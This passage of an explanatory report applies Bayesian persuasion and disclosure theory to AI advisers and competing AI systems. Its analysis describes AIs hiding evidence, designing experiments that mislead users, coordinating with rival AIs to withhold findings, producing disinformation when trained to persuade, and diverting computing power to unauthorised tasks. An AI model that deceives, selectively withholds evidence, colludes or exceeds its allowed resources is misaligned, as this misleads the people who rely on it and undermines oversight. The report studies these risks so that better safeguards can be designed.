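A second AI or an independent test could make the first AI more or less candid, depending on whether concealing or disclosing information lowers its payoff. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, using a model in which everyone starts with the same prior and each sender wants to push the receiver's belief in a fixed direction. If concealment lowers a sender's payoff, for example because auditors may punish it, more senders or better outside information lead each sender to disclose more. If disclosure lowers the sender's payoff, they lead each sender to disclose less, and the receiver can end up worse off overall. If neither does, other sources don't affect what a sender discloses.

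For example, suppose an AI wants the engineer to assign as high a probability as possible to a crack. The engineer will assign 10% if the AI shows its finding and 5% if it stays silent, so disclosure gains the AI 5 percentage points. Now the engineer announces a vibration test. An AI that shares the engineer's prior also assigns 10% after its finding, and it expects the test to shrink the gain from disclosure to 4.5 points. If disclosure has a downside equivalent to 4.8 points for the AI, it would have shown its finding without the test but will now keep quiet.

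With differing priors, this effect can reverse. If the AI is at 50% after its finding, it thinks an alarm is much more likely. An alarm would take the engineer from 10% to 30.8%, or from 5% to 17.4%, so the AI expects a gap of 7.4 points after the test and has more reason to show its finding than before. By contrast, the result for free messages doesn't need a common prior if each source's errors are independent. Whatever its prior, the AI expects that a higher belief before the test will leave the engineer with a higher belief after it, so it discloses the same findings with or without the test.

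### Choosing or training an AI adviser

The case for an adviser who disagrees with the user depends on the adviser being reluctant to search for evidence. A long investigation takes a human consultant time and effort, but an AI has a reason to avoid one only if its training or its computing budget penalises long searches. If developers can train an AI to search thoroughly, they do not need to motivate it with a different prior. An AI that shares the user's prior is then the better choice, by Che and Kartik's result for fixed effort. Their model also assumes that the adviser hides evidence whenever this serves its goal, but developers can try to train an AI directly not to do so.

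Developers can also make concealment harder. If the engineer can see a log of every file the AI opened and every test it ran, the AI can't pretend to have found nothing, and unravelling can work. Publishing how often the AI reports each kind of finding would help users interpret its silence, as it helped the receivers in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. Neither measure covers evidence the AI absorbed in training. An AI whose prior reflects ten thousand maintenance logs may be unable to produce any of them.

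Evidence from an AI can also be easy to forge. A language model can invent a source, and checking takes time. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the work of Grossman and Milgrom to AI output and argues that designers can often attract more use with flattery and signs of trustworthiness than with evidence that users can check. It suggests that users should demand evidence before accepting an answer, have other AI agents challenge the answer, and ask for a record of where each claim came from.

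A user may also doubt the AI's competence. Che and Kartik note that a decision maker who is unsure of an adviser's ability will attribute surprising findings partly to incompetence. An adviser with very different views expects to make such findings and have them discounted, so it has less reason to look for them. This is a reason to give an AI without a track record a prior closer to the user's.

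## How far can an AI steer us by choosing the evidence?

An AI that hides nothing can still influence an engineer by choosing which test to run. The AI picks the test before anyone knows the result, and the engineer knows how the test works and sees what it finds. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this situation, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. The model assumes a common prior. When priors differ, the AI has more reason to experiment, and the evidence it chooses can leave people worse off.

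### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30%.

The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation, one that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees a "guilty" result puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite updating correctly and knowing that only 30 are guilty.

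Kamenica and Gentzkow also gave a general method for finding the best experiment. Let v(q) be the sender's payoff when the receiver's posterior is q. An experiment splits the prior p into several posteriors q_i, which occur with probabilities τ_i and must average to p. Some experiment can produce any such split, so the most the sender can expect is

V(p) = max Σ τ_i v(q_i), subject to Σ τ_i q_i = p

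V is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v, so economists call the method concavification. The prosecutor's v is 0 when q is below 50% and 1 from there on. V rises in a straight line from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 50%, then stays level. At the prior of 30%, V is 0.6, the conviction rate above. A sender gains from experimenting exactly when V is higher than v at the prior.

### When the prosecutor and the judge disagree

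Now suppose the prosecutor believes that 60% of defendants are guilty, while the judge still believes 30%. The same investigation is still optimal, because the prosecutor wants the result "guilty" as often as possible for both kinds of defendant. The only limit is that this result must raise the judge's belief in guilt to 50%, and that depends on the judge's prior, not the prosecutor's. But the prosecutor now expects the judge to convict 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7 = 77.1% of defendants.

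Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, extend the method to any pair of priors that give every state some probability. They assume that the two parties agree on how reliable each experiment is. With r(s) = p_AI(s)/p_human(s), as in the reweighting identity, their formula links the two posteriors after any result:

q_AI(s) = r(s) · q_human(s) / Σ r(s′) · q_human(s′)

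For the prosecutor, who plays the AI's part, r is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for guilt and 0.4/0.7 = 4/7 for innocence. When the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50%, the prosecutor puts it at 1/(1 + 2/7) = 77.8%. The denominator, about 1.286, is the probability the prosecutor gives to the result "guilty" divided by the probability the judge gives to it, or 77.1% over 60%.

Whatever the experiment, one party's posterior determines the other's. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to change the receiver's mind, and affects only how likely the sender thinks each change is. This means concavification still works if v is plotted against the sender's own belief. The judge convicts once the prosecutor's belief in guilt reaches 77.8%, so the concave curve's height at the prosecutor's prior of 60% is 0.6/0.778, which again gives 77.1%.

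### Why disagreement gives a sender reason to experiment

Suppose an AI wants only to raise the engineer's probability of a crack, and values each extra percentage point equally. If they share a prior, no experiment helps, because the AI expects the engineer's belief to stay unchanged on average. If the AI starts at 50% and the engineer at 10%, the AI reveals everything. It expects the truth to raise the engineer's belief to 50% on average, and a single vibration test to raise it only to 16.7%. If the AI starts at 10% and the engineer at 50%, the AI reveals nothing, because it expects even one test to lower the engineer's belief to 35.6% on average.

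This tidy pattern holds with two states but generally fails with three. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects from it:

| Benefit of the policy | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |

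The politician already thinks the bureaucrat is far too optimistic, and expects the full truth to cut the bureaucrat's effort from 1.7 to 1.1. But suppose a pilot study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat thinks a benefit of 2 is five times as likely as a benefit of 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks the second result is 90% likely and so expects effort to average 1.8, while the bureaucrat thinks it is 60% likely and expects no change on average.

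Alonso and Câmara prove that such experiments nearly always exist. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- There are at least three states.
- The receiver's action depends smoothly on the receiver's expectation of a single quantity.
- The sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action, and a small change in the action matters to the sender in at least one state.

The sender then gains from some experiment for almost every pair of priors. The exceptions have measure zero, like a line drawn across a page. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, with diminishing returns, no experiment would help under a common prior. With differing priors, the sender gains, as the politician did, by choosing an experiment with favourable results that it thinks are more likely than the receiver does.

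The theorem doesn't cover the judge, whose verdict jumps at 50%. It guarantees only that the sender's gain is above zero, and it assumes that the sender can run any experiment without using any resources. An AI with a limited set of tests may find none that helps it.

Even a sender who thinks the receiver is too pessimistic often prefers evidence that doesn't fully reveal the state. If the sender values each unit of the receiver's action equally, full disclosure is optimal only if the ratio r(s) never falls as the states get better. Alonso and Câmara think this may explain why industry-funded studies often seem to favour their sponsors. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist and a politician with a common prior doesn't explain this, because the lobbyist in it commissions either a fully revealing study or none.

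The designers of a trial can leave out a question without falsifying anything. Alonso and Câmara describe tests of body cameras by some American police departments, in which every officer could watch the video before writing a report. Critics argued that watching the video first would influence the reports. The designers could have measured this effect at no extra cost by having some officers write first, but they chose not to. An AI that designs an evaluation or a pilot study for its users could leave out a question in the same way.

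### Can free evidence hurt us?

Good's theorem implies that free evidence can't lower the human's expected utility under the human's own prior, whatever the AI believes. The theorem applies because the human both weighs the evidence and makes the decision.

By anyone else's probabilities, including the true frequencies, partial evidence can make the human's decisions worse. The judge convicts at 50% and so cares equally about both kinds of wrong verdict. The following figures, calculated for this report, keep the judge's prior at 30% and vary the true share of guilty defendants:

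| Truly guilty | Right verdicts without the investigation | Right verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 61.4% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 82.9% |

A judge who overestimates guilt would do better with no investigation. The result "guilty" raises this judge's belief in guilt to 50%, which is enough to convict, but if only 10% of defendants are guilty, 79% of those who get that result are innocent. A fully revealing investigation could not do this harm, because it leads to the right verdict whatever anyone believed beforehand.

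There is a limit to the damage, also derived here. Let r(s) now be the true probability of each state divided by the human's. Some states make the human's decisions worse on average when the evidence arrives, and L is the expected loss from those states, weighted by the human's own prior. The human's prior implies that gains in the other states at least make up for L. It follows that

true expected harm ≤ (r_max − r_min) · L

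where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest values of r. In the first row of the table, r is 1/3 for guilt and 9/7 for innocence, and L is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The limit is 28.6 percentage points, exactly the fall from 90% to 61.4%. If the human's prior is close to the truth, r is close to 1 everywhere and little harm is possible.

Alonso and Câmara's theorem applies even to a sender who wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. Suppose the bureaucrat wants to estimate the policy's benefit accurately, and an AI with the politician's prior wants that estimate to be wrong. The pilot study raises the average squared error from 0.43 to 0.59 under the AI's prior but lowers it from 0.11 to 0.08 under the bureaucrat's. The bureaucrat would therefore gladly accept the study, even though the AI chose it to mislead.

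### A ceiling on how much we learn

Yachbes and Tardos ask how much useful information can reach a human when the AI designs its signals for its own benefit. Their model could describe a maintenance problem in which a string of n bits records which parts need replacing (1 means replace). The human scores a point for each bit guessed correctly, and the AI scores a point each time the human guesses 1, as it might if its maker sold the parts. The AI sees the whole string and must follow a signalling rule that the human knows.

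Their bound, that the human's expected score is at most half as high again as it would be without the AI, limits how much the human gains, not how much the human loses. Its proof first adds the two scores. If a is the guess and x the truth for one part, the human's point plus the AI's point is never more than 1 + x. Summing over parts and averaging gives

R + S ≤ n + P

where R is the human's expected score, S is the AI's, and P is the expected number of parts that need replacing. The more the AI gets, the less room there is for the human.

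The next step is to show that the AI can always get a fairly large share. It can draw a second string at random from the prior and show it beside the true one, without saying which is which. The human finds both equally likely, so is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best rule must do at least as well as this one. Together, the two steps give R ≤ (n + R₀)/2, where R₀ is the human's score from the prior alone. Since R₀ is at least n/2, R is at most 1.5 times R₀.

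If the parts fail independently, the human gains nothing. The AI treats each part as the prosecutor treats a defendant, flagging every bad part and just enough good ones to leave the human 50% sure that a flagged part is bad. Correlations between parts can help the human, because one signal affects the guesses about several parts at once and the AI can't always bring each guess to exactly 50%. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the human's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

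The step that adds the scores needs one prior for both players. The AI maximises S by its own probabilities, so its best rule puts a floor under S by those probabilities only, while the human's gain is R by the human's. Here is a case, worked out for this report, in which the ceiling fails. There are three parts and three possible strings, and a human who is indifferent guesses 1:

| String | Human's prior | AI's prior | Guess without the AI | Guess with the AI |
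|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 25% | 10% | 110 | 111 |
| 110 | 25% | 80% | 110 | 111 |
| 000 | 50% | 10% | 110 | 000 |

Under its best rule, the AI reveals 000 when it occurs and otherwise reports only that the string is one of the other two. Under the human's prior, the human's score rises from 1.75 to 2.75, a ratio of 11/7, which is above 3/2. Under the AI's prior, the score falls from 2.7 to 2.2, because the AI considers 110 by far the most likely string and its signal makes the human replace the third part, which the AI believes is probably fine.

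Without a common prior, the human still expects to score at least R₀ by the human's own prior. That prior now gives no upper bound tighter than n, the number of bits, so the ratio is at most 2. A version of the proof still works under the AI's prior, because both scores can be averaged with the AI's probabilities. If h_i and a_i are the probabilities that the human and the AI give to part i needing replacement, the human's score is at most n − Σ h_i(1 − a_i), which is 2.675 for the three parts. But under the AI's prior, the human's score can drop below its original value, as the fall to 2.2 shows.

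### An AI that doesn't know our prior

So far the prosecutor has known the judge's prior exactly. If the prosecutor knows only that it is between 20% and 40%, the original investigation becomes risky, because a judge who starts at 20% reaches only 36.8% after "guilty" and acquits everyone. A prosecutor who prepares for the worst case will design an investigation that returns "guilty" for 1/4 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. The prosecutor, who still believes that 60% of defendants are guilty, then expects 70% of them to be convicted instead of 77.1%. A judge who starts at 30% expects 82.5% of verdicts to be right instead of 70%.

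*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies senders who plan for the worst prior in this way. The best experiment needs only two results, and the sender uses it to hedge. In Kosterina's 2017 draft, the sender knows least about the receiver's prior on the states where the two disagree about the best action, and the best signal recommends the sender's preferred action with some probability in every state. A sender who knew that prior might instead give up on some states and concentrate on others.

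A sender's ignorance can help the receiver even more. Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, find that a cautious sender who knows nothing about the receiver's private information does best by disclosing everything. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without priors*, study senders who minimise regret, the gap between what they get and what they could have got with full knowledge. They find that slight uncertainty makes such a sender more truthful, but greater uncertainty can make it lie more often than a fully informed one. Concealing our priors from an AI is therefore an unreliable defence, because its effect depends on how the AI handles uncertainty. Alonso and Câmara also show that a sender who gains from persuading one receiver still gains when the receiver's possible priors are not too spread out.

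### Receivers who miss a connection

Priors can differ because one party overlooks how two facts are related. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) describes a company that wants to continue a project only if it is profitable, and a consultant who wants it to continue only if it is sustainable. The company knows that 30% of such projects are profitable and 35% are sustainable, but wrongly treats the two as independent. The first row of the table shows the true probabilities in the paper's example. The second row shows an alternative constructed for this report, with the same overall rates.

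| | Unsustainable, loss-making | Unsustainable, profitable | Sustainable, loss-making | Sustainable, profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, their example | 50% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| True, alternative | 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% |
| Company's belief in both | 45.5% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.5% |

If the company knew the true probabilities, the consultant would recommend continuing every sustainable project, and as many unsustainable but profitable ones as it could while keeping the advice believable. The company would then make the right decision 70% of the time, no more often than if it ended every project without advice.

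In Senkov and Kerman's example, the company is protected by overestimating how often sustainable projects lose money. To be believed, the consultant has to recommend 72% of the unsustainable but profitable projects instead of 33%, and the company then decides correctly 75.8% of the time. In the alternative case, the consultant does best by recommending every sustainable and profitable project, 43% of the sustainable but unprofitable ones, and no unsustainable ones. The company then decides correctly only 62.1% of the time, which is worse than it would have done without a consultant. In both cases it expects to be right 70% of the time.

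Senkov and Kerman prove that, in this model, the mistake can harm the receiver only if it makes the states in which both parties want the same action seem more likely than they are, and can help only if it makes them seem less likely. A person who asks an AI about an unfamiliar field may not know which mistake they are making.

A receiver may also assign zero probability to some states, and ordinary evidence can't raise it. Senkov and Kerman cite 2019 work by the economist Simone Galperti on receivers who rule out some states or think them very unlikely. In those states, the sender persuades them only with sufficiently surprising evidence. For example, an engineer might be certain that bearings can't crack. A result that could never come from a sound bearing then forces the engineer to adopt a new view of what is possible, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine that view.

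### Evidence that takes time

An AI that has exactly the same goals as the human, and differs only in its prior, has no reason to make an experiment less informative if the results arrive at once. It could do no better than to learn the truth and choose the action itself. Revealing the truth to the human leads to the same outcome, because the human will then choose the same action.

The argument weakens when evidence accumulates slowly and people have to act in the meantime. In *Slow persuasion*, the sender provides more information when it is more patient or when evidence arrives faster. It comes close to revealing the full truth if evidence arrives fast enough, but stops short if evidence arrives slowly enough, the priors differ, and at least two actions could each be best.

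Its example has a planner who initially thinks a problem is 50% likely to be real and a public that thinks it is 20% likely. A policy yields +2 in each period if the problem is real and −1 if it isn't, so both favor the policy when they put the probability above 1/3. Research continues until it either shows that the problem isn't real or brings the public to 1/3, at which point the public adopts the policy. The planner is then at 2/3 and stops the research. Further findings might push the public back below 1/3 while the planner still wanted the policy, and if evidence arrives slowly, that disagreement could last a long time.

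Stopping there yields 0.75 a period in the long run under the planner's prior, compared with 1 from learning the full truth. Under the public's prior, stopping there yields 0, compared with 0.4 from learning the full truth, because the public adopts the policy at the point where it expects no benefit. The planner also does worse the further the public's prior is from its own, but this gap would not matter if the truth were available at once.

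*Slow persuasion* concludes that contracts which align people's preferences are not generally enough to make them produce information. Likewise, training an AI to share our goals is not generally enough to make it produce information. An AI that can run thousands of simulated tests in an afternoon is close to the case where information arrives quickly, and it has little reason to stop early. But an AI studying the ten-year effects of an economic policy may stop as soon as its users are barely convinced.

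## Does competition between AI systems protect the user?

A user who can't trust any single AI can consult several. If one hides an inconvenient finding, a rival with the opposite interest may gain by revealing it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., revised February 2026) turns this idea into theorems. The proofs add up different AIs' expected gains, a step that can fail when the AIs have different priors.

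### What the theorems promise

Each AI first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes its reply to any message given what it has observed. A deployed model with fixed weights is one such rule. The user learns the rules, questions the AIs and then takes an action. All the AIs observe the same evidence, and the user may have other evidence. The user and the AIs share a prior, which is common knowledge. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

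The AIs can each be badly misaligned as long as some weighted average of their utilities stays within ε of the user's, up to a constant, for every action in every state. The paper calls this condition market alignment. Rival drug companies' models could meet it because each company gains sales that another loses. Many AIs could also meet it if their developers all aimed at the user's utility and made independent, random errors. With 10 actions and 10 states, the paper's formula implies that 415 such AIs are enough for a simple average of their utilities to come within 0.1 of the user's with 95% probability.

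The benchmark is the utility the user could expect from one perfectly aligned AI. The theorems limit how far below it the user can fall in any equilibrium:

| What the user does | Extra condition | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every AI, then takes the best action | An aligned AI could teach the user which action is best given all the evidence | 2ε |
| Reports honest estimates to every AI, then chooses better actions more often | The user's evidence matters less once the AIs' evidence is known, and vice versa | 2ε, plus terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices |
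| Tries out every AI, then uses only the best | None | 2ε |

### Adding up the incentives

Suppose one AI switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would choose. In the simplest version of the proof, the user would then reach at least the benchmark, and would act the same way whichever AI had switched. In equilibrium, no AI expects to gain from switching, so under one shared prior the sum of their utilities U_i, weighted by w_i, can't be expected to rise either:

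E[Σ w_i U_i after the switch] ≤ E[Σ w_i U_i in equilibrium]

Market alignment means that each sum is within ε of the user's utility minus a constant c. Therefore

benchmark − c − ε ≤ E[user's utility in equilibrium] − c + ε

The constant cancels, so the user falls at most 2ε short. If the user did much worse than that, at least one AI would gain by becoming helpful.

Competition protects the user only if the AIs respond to each other. In one of the paper's examples, a judge earns 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's utilities add up to the judge's, so the market is perfectly aligned. But if each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence arranges its evidence so that the judge acquits half the guilty. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of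 2.

### Two drug makers, one prior or two

The following example, invented for this report, shows the effect a second prior can have. A doctor gives every patient drug A unless there is reason to prefer drug B. Half the patients carry a gene that makes B work better. The makers of A and B have each built an AI that can see the gene test results, but the doctor can't see them. Nobody yet knows whether B causes serious harm years later.

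For a carrier, switching from A to B is worth +2 to the doctor if B causes no late harm and −8 if it does. For anyone else, the corresponding values are −4 and −14. Each maker's AI values the patient's health as the doctor does, but it also counts its maker's gain or loss from a switch, which is −2 for A's maker and +2 for B's. These biases cancel, so the average of the two AIs' utilities equals the doctor's utility in every case, and ε is 0.

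| Expected value of switching a carrier to B | Doctor | A's AI | B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone puts late harm at 10% | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| B's AI puts it at 50%, the others at 10% | +1 | −1 | −1 |

When the doctor and the AIs share one prior, B's AI gains by revealing the gene test, and the doctor gives B to carriers. With two priors, one for the doctor and one for the AIs, both AIs expect to lose 1 whenever a carrier gets B and 7 whenever anyone else does. Neither will reveal anything that might lead the doctor to prescribe B, so there is an equilibrium in which both stay silent. By the doctor's prior, their silence loses an average of 0.5 per patient, even though the theorem's condition on utilities still holds exactly.

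The direction of the disagreement matters. B's AI would still reveal the test if it put the probability of late harm below 40%. An AI that is too optimistic about its maker's product has more reason to show favourable evidence. The protection fails here because B's AI is more pessimistic than the doctor about the drug its maker sells, perhaps because the company trained it to be cautious about its own products.

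Removing the commercial bias doesn't help if the AIs share a prior that the doctor rejects. Suppose neither AI cares about sales and both put the probability of late harm at 50%. Each expects a switch to leave a carrier worse off by 3, so again both can stay silent. AIs trained on much the same data could easily share such a prior, and adding more of them would not protect the doctor. If late harm is that likely, though, their silence saves patients from a bad decision.

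### A condition that allows for different priors

The AIs' expected gains can't be added when each AI uses its own prior, but the reweighting identity can rewrite them all as expectations under the user's prior. Let r_i(y) be AI *i*'s prior probability of state y divided by the user's, and suppose everyone agrees how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. The condition derived here is that, for some non-negative weights v_i,

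Σ v_i · r_i(y) · U_i(a, y) + c(y)

comes within ε of the user's utility for every action a and state y. The rest of the proof then goes through unchanged, and by the user's own prior, the user falls at most 2ε short of the benchmark. The weights need not add up to 1. The offset c(y) can vary with the state, because no conversation changes the probability the user's prior gives to each state. If the parties also disagree about how reliable the evidence is, the multipliers must depend on the evidence as well.

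In the drug example, the multiplier r for B's AI is 5 if there is late harm and 5/9 if there isn't. Switching a carrier is worth −6 to this AI if there is late harm and +4 if there isn't, so the reweighted values are −30 and +2.2. A's AI has a multiplier of 1, so its values stay at −10 and 0. To match the doctor's +2 when there is no late harm, B's AI needs a weight of 0.9. When there is late harm, that weight contributes −27, which is already below the doctor's −8, and any weight on A's AI lowers the total further.

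The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Because advice cannot depend on facts that nobody has observed, the match only has to hold on average over those facts, given each possible body of evidence. Even this weaker condition fails for the drug makers, because no non-negative mixture of −1 and −1 gives +1.

If the original condition holds and the priors are close, a simpler bound is available. The user then falls short by at most

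2ε + Σ w_i ν_i

where ν_i is the prior distance between AI *i* and the user, the sum of the differences in their probabilities. An AI at 11% and a user at 10% are only 0.02 apart. But if one of two equally weighted AIs is at 50%, the extra term is 0.4, which is a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random errors in priors can also cancel across many AIs. If the multipliers r_i average 1 in every state and vary independently of the AIs' errors about goals, the products r_i · U_i average out to the user's utility. Larger multipliers mean more AIs are needed. If r can reach 5, the formula for independent errors gives 25 times as many, which raises 415 to about 10,400. Adding more AIs won't cancel errors that come from shared training data.

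### When the user questions every AI

When the user questions every AI and then takes the best action, the new condition is the only fix needed. If any one of the AIs shares its raw evidence, the user can work out the best action using their own prior.

The user who reports honest estimates follows quantal response, a rule under which better actions are more likely but not certain. The theorem for this user depends on the common prior in another way, because its proof uses Aaronson's agreement theorem to show that the user's and an AI's estimates will converge. The proof then uses the condition that their evidence overlaps to show that the agreed estimates are accurate. This condition excludes cases like the two gauges that reveal a defect only when someone compares them.

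If the AI uses its own prior, the estimates may never converge, as when one party stayed at 50% and the other at 25% in the batch example. The remedy, also derived in this report, is to change the reference rule in the proof. An AI that knows the user's prior could commit to reporting the estimates that someone with that prior would reach from the AI's evidence. The conversation then proceeds as if both had the same prior, whatever the AI believes. But the AI still judges the chance that the conversation fails by its own probabilities, so that chance can be larger by a factor of up to the AI's highest multiplier.

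Even with a common prior, this guarantee can require an implausibly long conversation. The paper's formula gives 120 trillion rounds to limit the error in each action's estimated value to 0.1 with 95% probability when there are two possible actions.

### Trying each AI and keeping the best

The remaining theorem needs the fewest assumptions. After the AIs commit to their rules, the user works out how much each AI would help and uses only the most helpful one. If the user were doing more than 2ε worse than the benchmark, the user would choose any AI that switched to the fully helpful rule. The outcome would then be the same whichever AI switched, so the AIs' incentives can be summed as before.

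In the model, the user compares the AIs by their expected utility "over the prior distribution". When priors differ, the user's probabilities determine which AI is chosen, but each AI uses its own probabilities to decide whether being chosen is worthwhile. The drug makers' AIs can therefore both stay silent in this game as well. The doctor would choose an AI that revealed the gene test, but neither AI considers it worthwhile to reveal the test in order to be chosen.

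A real trial would use observed frequencies instead of either prior. A doctor could run each AI on past patients and keep the one with the best average outcome. This is better than using the doctor's prior if the cases are representative. Estimating the average scores of five AIs to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 6,600 independent cases, by a standard statistical bound.

But the trial only ranks the AIs on offer. Test cases can replace a shared prior only if they also determine what the AIs expect. That could happen if every developer trained its model to maximise its own objective on the same kind of cases, scored by actual outcomes. Every expectation in the proof would then be an average over the same frequencies, and the user would get the guarantee for cases of that kind.

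This substitute fails where outcomes are slow, rare or new. A six-month trial can't reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear, so B's AI could stay at 50% and the doctor at 10%. Relying on the trial also means assuming that each AI will keep behaving as it did when tested. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that commitment may become a less suitable assumption as AI agents retain more memory and change over time.

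Users may also judge AIs by how appealing their answers are. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose for both. In a separate test, people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of comparisons. These audiences rewarded persuasive messages without checking them against outcomes, so competition for their approval doesn't provide the incentive the theorem relies on.

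Prices may discipline AIs in another way. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that can divert computing power from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone, which weakens the discipline.

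Most AIs serve many people at once. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models many users who each choose one AI. If companies can tailor their AIs to each user, and a version of market alignment holds for each user, every user does about as well as they would with an aligned AI that knows only what all the AIs know. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, some equilibria reveal almost nothing useful. These results assume a common prior. Without one, the replacement condition would have to hold separately for every user, with multipliers calculated against that user's prior.

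### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AIs can match a user's utility better than any single AI does. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and treated its ratings as the user's utility. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 rewordings of its instructions, each of which served as a separate AI. The best combination with non-negative weights had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. On MovieLens, where real people's average film ratings served as the user's utility, the reduction was about 75%. The weights mattered, since a simple average of the MovieLens AIs did worse than the best one alone.

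They also used OpinionQA, a set of opinion polls answered by people and by nine language models. Combinations of models again came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models.

Finally, they computed equilibria of the game in which the user keeps the best AI, using small tables of utilities and up to six AIs. The user's utility never fell below the promised level, though in some cases it only matched it. Moving from one AI to two usually raised the user's utility significantly.

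These results support the idea that utilities can combine well, but most of them measure average error, while ε is the largest gap for any action in any state. They also don't test differing priors, because the 100 AIs in the ETHICS test were one model under different instructions and the simulated players all used the same probabilities. Poll answers mix beliefs with values, so answers can match closely even if the beliefs and values behind them don't. To test the replacement condition, researchers would also have to elicit each AI's probabilities and multiply its utilities by them.

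### Competing senders in economics

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica had already extended the prosecutor's one-sender problem to several senders in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016). In their model, every sender can run any experiment at no cost, and the receiver sees all the results. A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain from a further experiment at any belief the receiver might end up with.

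This test examines one sender at a time, so it never adds expectations across senders. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume a common prior, but they also let each sender's utility depend on the state in any way. Multiplying a sender's utility by r_i(y) gives another utility of that kind. Two of their results therefore survive any differences in priors, as long as everyone gives every state some probability:

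- With two or more senders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because no sender can undo it alone.
- Adding senders to a group of at least two can only eliminate equilibria, and it never eliminates full disclosure.

The drug makers' AIs fit this pattern if we treat the gene test's result as the state. If both reveal it, neither can gain by withholding it, so a good equilibrium exists alongside the bad one. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that when one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender weakly prefers the less informative one. AIs that can coordinate may therefore agree to withhold the result.

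Their results about opposed senders are less robust. Making two senders' interests more opposed eliminates equilibria in a similar way, but after reweighting, this argument works only if the senders share a prior, though the receiver's can differ. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that when senders' interests are directly opposed, they typically reveal the state in every equilibrium. If their priors differ, two such senders may both expect to lose from disclosure, just as two people may both expect to win a bet.

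Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who chooses one sender, much like the user who keeps the best AI. Every equilibrium gives the receiver all the information that matters if each sender thinks there is even a small chance that a rival wants what the receiver wants. This result doesn't require market alignment. In their example, a policymaker who chooses one of two experts always makes the right decision, while one who listens to both may do little better than a coin toss. They too assume a common prior.

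All the AIs in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* see the same evidence. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) consider senders who each see only part of the state, such as two sellers who each know the quality of their own product and a buyer who purchases from one of them or neither. Suppose each product is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other, and the buyer tosses a coin between two good ones. If the rival is honest, an honest seller makes a sale 37.5% of the time and one who always reports "good" makes a sale 50% of the time, so honesty is not an equilibrium even with a common prior.

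Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can restore honesty by committing in advance to a purchasing rule. Under one such rule, the probability that the buyer chooses a seller equals the probability the buyer assigns to that seller's product being good and the rival's being bad, plus half the probability the buyer assigns to both being good. A seller then gains nothing by being vague, because the seller expects the buyer's belief to stay the same on average.

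The proof covers any prior that gives every state some probability, but the buyer and the sellers must share it. Suppose the two products' qualities are independent, and the buyer thinks one seller's product is 80% likely to be good, while that seller, before checking it, thinks it is 20% likely. By the seller's prior, committing to reveal nothing makes a sale four times as likely as committing to honesty.

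## What should an AI do for people who disagree about the facts?

A single AI may act for several people, such as a family sharing a household robot or two countries sharing a security system. If they want different things, the AI has to compromise between them. If they also have different priors, a compromise that every side welcomes today may later give one of them control.

### Harsanyi's theorem

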